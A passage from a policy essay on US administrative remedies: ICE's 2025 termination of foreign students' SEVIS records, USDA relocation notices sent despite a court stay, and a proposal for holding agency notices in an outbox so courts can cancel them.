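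The majority thought the states had probably sued in the wrong court, because a separate court hears claims for payment under government contracts. It then compared what each side could recover later. The government had said it was unlikely to get the grant money back once paid. No recipient had promised to return the money, and the judge had not required a bond, a deposit to cover such a loss. The states had said they could afford to keep their programmes running, and they could collect the money later if they won.

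Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson disputed this comparison in her dissent. About $65 million remained in the grants, and no evidence showed that recipients had rushed to withdraw it in the 25 days since the order. Recipients usually claimed for expenses they had already incurred, and the department could monitor every withdrawal and had legal ways to recover money. The states' *Opposition to Application* (2025) also quoted a lower court's remark that the department had not rebutted the claim that it could stop an improper withdrawal.

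Boston's public schools had dismissed several full-time employees, and California State University had ended its support for 26 trainee teachers. A payment after the lawsuit would not restore the months those trainees had missed.

The majority and Jackson were therefore each concerned with an effect that could not be undone, the majority with money leaving the department and Jackson with the programmes closing. A short hold on each withdrawal would have weakened the government's argument, since the department could have examined a suspicious request before paying it. The decision is also a poor precedent for cases about people with no savings, because a claimant who cannot pay her rent could not tell a court that she has the money to wait.

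### The students' records

In spring 2025 ICE ended the records of thousands of foreign students in SEVIS, the government's database for tracking them. The office that runs SEVIS had ended about six records on its own initiative in all of 2024. It ended about 5,500 between January and early May 2025, according to Judge Sparkle Sooknanan's *Memorandum Opinion* of 18 March 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

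An ICE official explained the selection to another judge, Ana Reyes, at a hearing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). Over two or three weeks, 10 to 20 employees and some contractors ran just under 1.3 million students' names in batches against a national police database and found more than 16,000 matches. Further checks, partly to confirm that the matched records concerned the same person, reduced these to about 6,400.

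The police database also lists missing people and people who were arrested but never convicted, so a correct match did not mean that the student had committed a crime.

ICE sent the names to the State Department, which issues visas, in daily lists. The e-mails about one list of 735 students show how quickly officials reached a decision:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2025, 4:58 p.m. | ICE sends the list to the State Department |
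| 2 April, 3:35 p.m. | The State Department replies that it will revoke the valid visas and asks ICE to end the records of students without one |
| 2 April, 3:50 p.m. | A division chief on the ICE side instructs staff to end all the records |

The State Department's e-mail had not asked ICE to end the records of students with valid visas. The division chief added them within 15 minutes. The American magazine Reason quotes a third judge who attributed the 15 minutes to the State Department, but the e-mails' timestamps contradict this.

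One of the 735 students, Akshar Patel, had been stopped for speeding, and a court had dismissed the case. The government's lawyer told Reyes that Patel had been in the country lawfully throughout, and that ending a record was only a signal for his university or another agency to look into his case. But ICE had selected "failure to maintain status" as the reason for ending his record. Under guidance on a government website, students whose records were ended for that reason had to leave immediately or apply for reinstatement. The lawyer conceded that ICE had not necessarily selected the right reason.

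ICE later searched for mistaken identities and corrected 23 false matches. This check could not have helped Patel, because ICE had identified Patel correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. Someone who read the entries during a hold might have caught such errors. Another student's entry, for example, included the word "DISMISSED" in capital letters. As a gentler first step, Reyes suggested writing to the universities and asking them to check the students concerned.

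### What reactivation left in place

Students sued across the country, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists the suits individually. One of Patel's lawyers represented about 125 students and told Reyes that none had received a warning. After judges began to issue emergency orders, ICE reactivated all the records it had ended under the programme, which also helped students who could not afford a lawyer.

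Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, who had studied computer science in Texas, had an entry for a shoplifting charge that a court had dismissed in 2023. She sued on 11 April 2025 and obtained a temporary restraining order ten days later. ICE then reactivated her record, retroactive to the date of termination.

However, the State Department had revoked Bushireddy's visa in the meantime and did not restore it. She could stay in the United States, but if she visited her family in India she would need a new visa to return. Her lawyer said that no court would review a refusal.

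The student's SEVIS record also still shows that ICE once ended it, because nobody can delete a record's history. An agency needs such a history to find the people it owes a correction. But a later official may misread the student's entry, so the agency should attach an explanation to it.

The government argued that the reactivation had made Bushireddy's case moot. It had to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat its conduct and that it had completely removed the effects. Sooknanan found that it had shown neither. She prohibited the government from ending Bushireddy's SEVIS record for any reason not found in a statute or regulation. The order protects Bushireddy from a repeat of the government's conduct but does not restore her visa.

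### Relocation notices after a stay

A court order stops a notice only if it reaches whoever sends the notice. AGDAILY's *USDA presses judge to lift the stay blocking 2,600 relocations* says that USDA plans to move about 2,600 employees, many of them out of the Washington area. Farm Policy News reported that employees who decline to move will effectively resign or retire. An employee who receives a notice must therefore make a choice that may be hard to reverse.

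Government Executive (2026) reported that USDA was still sending notices in July 2026, though a court had scheduled a hearing for 1 September on whether to block the plan. It also reported that in September one judge let the relocations proceed for the time being. But in a separate lawsuit, Judge Vince Chhabria stayed the reorganisation on 13 October. His order bars USDA from closing offices or moving employees beyond their local commuting area until at least 11 December, according to KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks federal plan to relocate US Forest Service to Utah*.

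Chhabria found that USDA had "almost certainly" violated limits Congress placed on its spending. He also wrote that the order was necessary to prevent irreparable harm to employees, according to KPCW's *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from moving Forest Service headquarters to Utah* (2026). The National Law Review's *District Court Stays Planned USDA Reorganization* (2026) reports that he applied the stay to everyone affected because a final judgment might otherwise come too late to undo the plan.

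Even so, the order does not require employees to return if they had already moved and started work elsewhere, according to WFIU/WTIU News' *Federal judge pauses USDA reorganization that includes Indianapolis hub* (2026).

The stay also covers "any other notice or directive of reassignment or relocation". Heckman (2026) reported on 29 October, in *USDA sends more relocation notices, seemingly in violation of court order*, that USDA had sent more of them anyway. USDA's second-largest agency then sent "corrected" notices telling employees that they were not being relocated, Heckman (2026) reported in *USDA’s request to lift stay on employee relocations denied by federal judge*. Someone at USDA may have ignored or misread the stay. The notices would also have gone out if a relay had been working through a batch from before the order and nobody had told its operator to stop.

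### Delays that begin with the notice

US law gives people time to object to some decisions, but that time usually starts when they receive a notice. For example, the 60-day notice period for federal layoffs gave Congress time to reverse most of the shutdown layoffs before they took effect. The agency must also notify the employee's union, and the president can shorten the period to as little as 30 days in unforeseeable circumstances.

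The Privacy Act also requires a delay when an agency wants to cut benefits because a computer comparison of records suggests that the claimant is not entitled to them. The agency must normally first verify the result independently, tell the claimant what it found and give her time to respond. She has 30 days if the benefit programme sets no response period. The agency can act sooner if waiting would threaten public health or safety.

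ICE had found the foreign students by comparing records, but the Privacy Act did not help them because, as Sooknanan notes, only US citizens and permanent residents can sue under it.

| Delay | When it begins | What it can prevent | What has already left the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a layoff | When the employee receives the notice | The dismissal | The news that she will lose her job |
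| Verification of a computer match | Before the agency cuts a benefit | A cut based on a false match | Nothing, unless the agency asks an outsider to verify it |
| Time to respond to a computer match | When the agency sends its findings | A cut that the claimant can show is wrong | The news that her benefit is in doubt |
| Hold in the outbox | When the decision commits | The notice itself | Nothing, if no earlier step has disclosed it |

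A hold can spare the employee from ever reading a mistaken notice. If she does receive one, the notice period gives her time to spot the mistake, and she may know more about her own case than any reviewer. An agency should therefore not deduct the hold from the notice period, because that would leave less time for the person most likely to notice the mistake.

### Turning an order into a cancellation

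After a court blocked government-wide layoffs for a time in 2025, USDA published a list of actions it would stop taking, such as carrying out existing layoff notices. Officials then had to apply that list in every office. For notices still in an outbox, the agency could do much of this with a database command:

1. The agency's lawyers send the order to the person who runs the relay, and she stops it.
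2. The lawyers and the database staff translate the order into a search. For the October stay, they would need each employee's present and proposed workplace, because USDA may still move people between offices in the Washington area.
3. A single command cancels every matching notice that is still held.
4. The database rejects new notices of this kind while the order is in force.
5. The program lists the notices it has cancelled and any that the relay released after the judge signed the order. The agency gives both lists to the court.
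6. The operator restarts the relay for everything else.

The third step needs the same safeguard as a clerk's last-moment cancellation. If the lawyers are unsure whether the order covers a notice, they can leave the notice on hold and ask the judge.

Cancelling the notices is safer than postponing them until 11 December, when the stay is due to end. Postponed notices would go out automatically on that date even if the judge had extended the stay, unless someone had updated the outbox. If the stay ends, the agency can create new notices from current records, each with its own hold.

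A court can order a correction for people who already have their notices, since a cancellation does not help them. In April 2025 Judge William Alsup required USDA to write individually to probationary employees it had dismissed and tell them that their dismissals were part of a mass termination and had nothing to do with their performance. USDA included this statement but added that it was appealing the order. An employee could show the letter to a new employer, though the addition may have made it less convincing.

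### Who has to know that a batch is waiting

US federal courts can decide only disputes that someone brings to them, so a judge cannot cancel a batch that nobody has mentioned in court, even if the judge has access to the outbox. Someone outside the agency who can sue, such as a union, therefore has to know about the batch before the hold ends. The relay's operator and the agency's lawyers also need to know about it so that they can carry out an order quickly.

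The students' case shows why a delay alone is not enough. For several weeks, ICE and the State Department exchanged lists of their names while the students' records were still active. This accidental delay protected hardly anyone, because the students and their universities did not know about it.

The agency cannot tell the people on the list, since that would release the notice. It could tell a union how many notices are waiting, what kind they are, which law they rely on and when they will go out. The judge in the tax-address case similarly required the IRS to announce further disclosures 72 hours in advance. A count of waiting notices would also help with disputes of fact. According to KPCW, USDA told the court that it expected to relocate about 250 employees, roughly a tenth of the number in its published plans.

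Even a count can cause alarm. If a union learns that 1,000 dismissals are pending at an agency with 5,000 employees, all 5,000 may worry. The agency could instead give the details to the court under seal and to the union's lawyers on condition of confidentiality. This would also suit investigations in which a suspect might flee if warned.

Courts also normally review only an agency's final decisions. Sooknanan treated the end of a SEVIS record as final because ICE had nothing left to decide. A government lawyer could argue that a notice is not final while somebody can still cancel it. That argument would be stronger if the notice needed an official's approval than if the relay was due to send it automatically. Congress could remove the doubt by giving unions an explicit right to challenge a held batch.

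### Officials who do not want to wait

The agency runs its own outbox, so its leaders can shorten the hold or bypass it by having managers telephone the employees. Officials also have some power over statutory delays. The actions on USDA's 2025 list included approving waivers that shorten the legal notice period for layoffs. A week after Chhabria's stay, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said the department was "full-bore ahead" with the reorganisation, according to AP's *Agriculture secretary says agency is “full-bore ahead” on Forest Service reorganization*.

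Congress could set a minimum hold for certain notices, as it has done for the notice period. The agency could also give the relay's passwords to a unit that does not report to the officials who make the decisions. It could send its inspector general, who investigates misconduct at the agency, a copy of every change to the hold.

None of this would stop a determined official from giving notice by telephone. But a court order can cover notices sent by any route, and a log kept elsewhere would help a judge determine whether someone deliberately shortened the hold after the order or merely failed to stop the relay. The judge could then use that evidence to decide how to respond to the October relocation notices, for example.

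### Delay and lawful policy

Delay can also obstruct a policy that turns out to be lawful. USDA asked Chhabria to lift the stay because it was preventing the Forest Service from filling "critical" positions (Heckman, 2026, *USDA asks judge to lift employee relocation stay*). AGDAILY reports that the Forest Service had 25 vacancies for fire managers and their assistants. It also needed directors for 10 of its 14 avalanche centres, and would probably fill those posts too late for the coming season. USDA also said that about 30 research employees might lose their jobs if they could not relocate. Chhabria refused to lift the stay.

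These problems are serious, but they come from a stay of about two months. A hold before notice would normally last hours or days, depending on how much harm the delay would do. An outbox could also make the stay less disruptive if each row recorded whether the employee had asked to move. A judge could then exempt voluntary reassignments, which the Forest Service says number about 2,500 a year, and still block the forced ones.

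Opponents of a policy might use every hold to file another lawsuit. To limit this, the period for outside objections should have a fixed length, after which the agency may send the notices unless a judge has ordered otherwise. To get such an order, the opponents would still have to persuade the judge that they were likely to win.

Acting too early can also harm the government. When USDA moved hundreds of Washington jobs to Missouri in 2019, many employees resigned instead of relocating, according to AGDAILY. Even if the move had later been reversed, the government could not have forced them to return, as was also the case at NIOSH.
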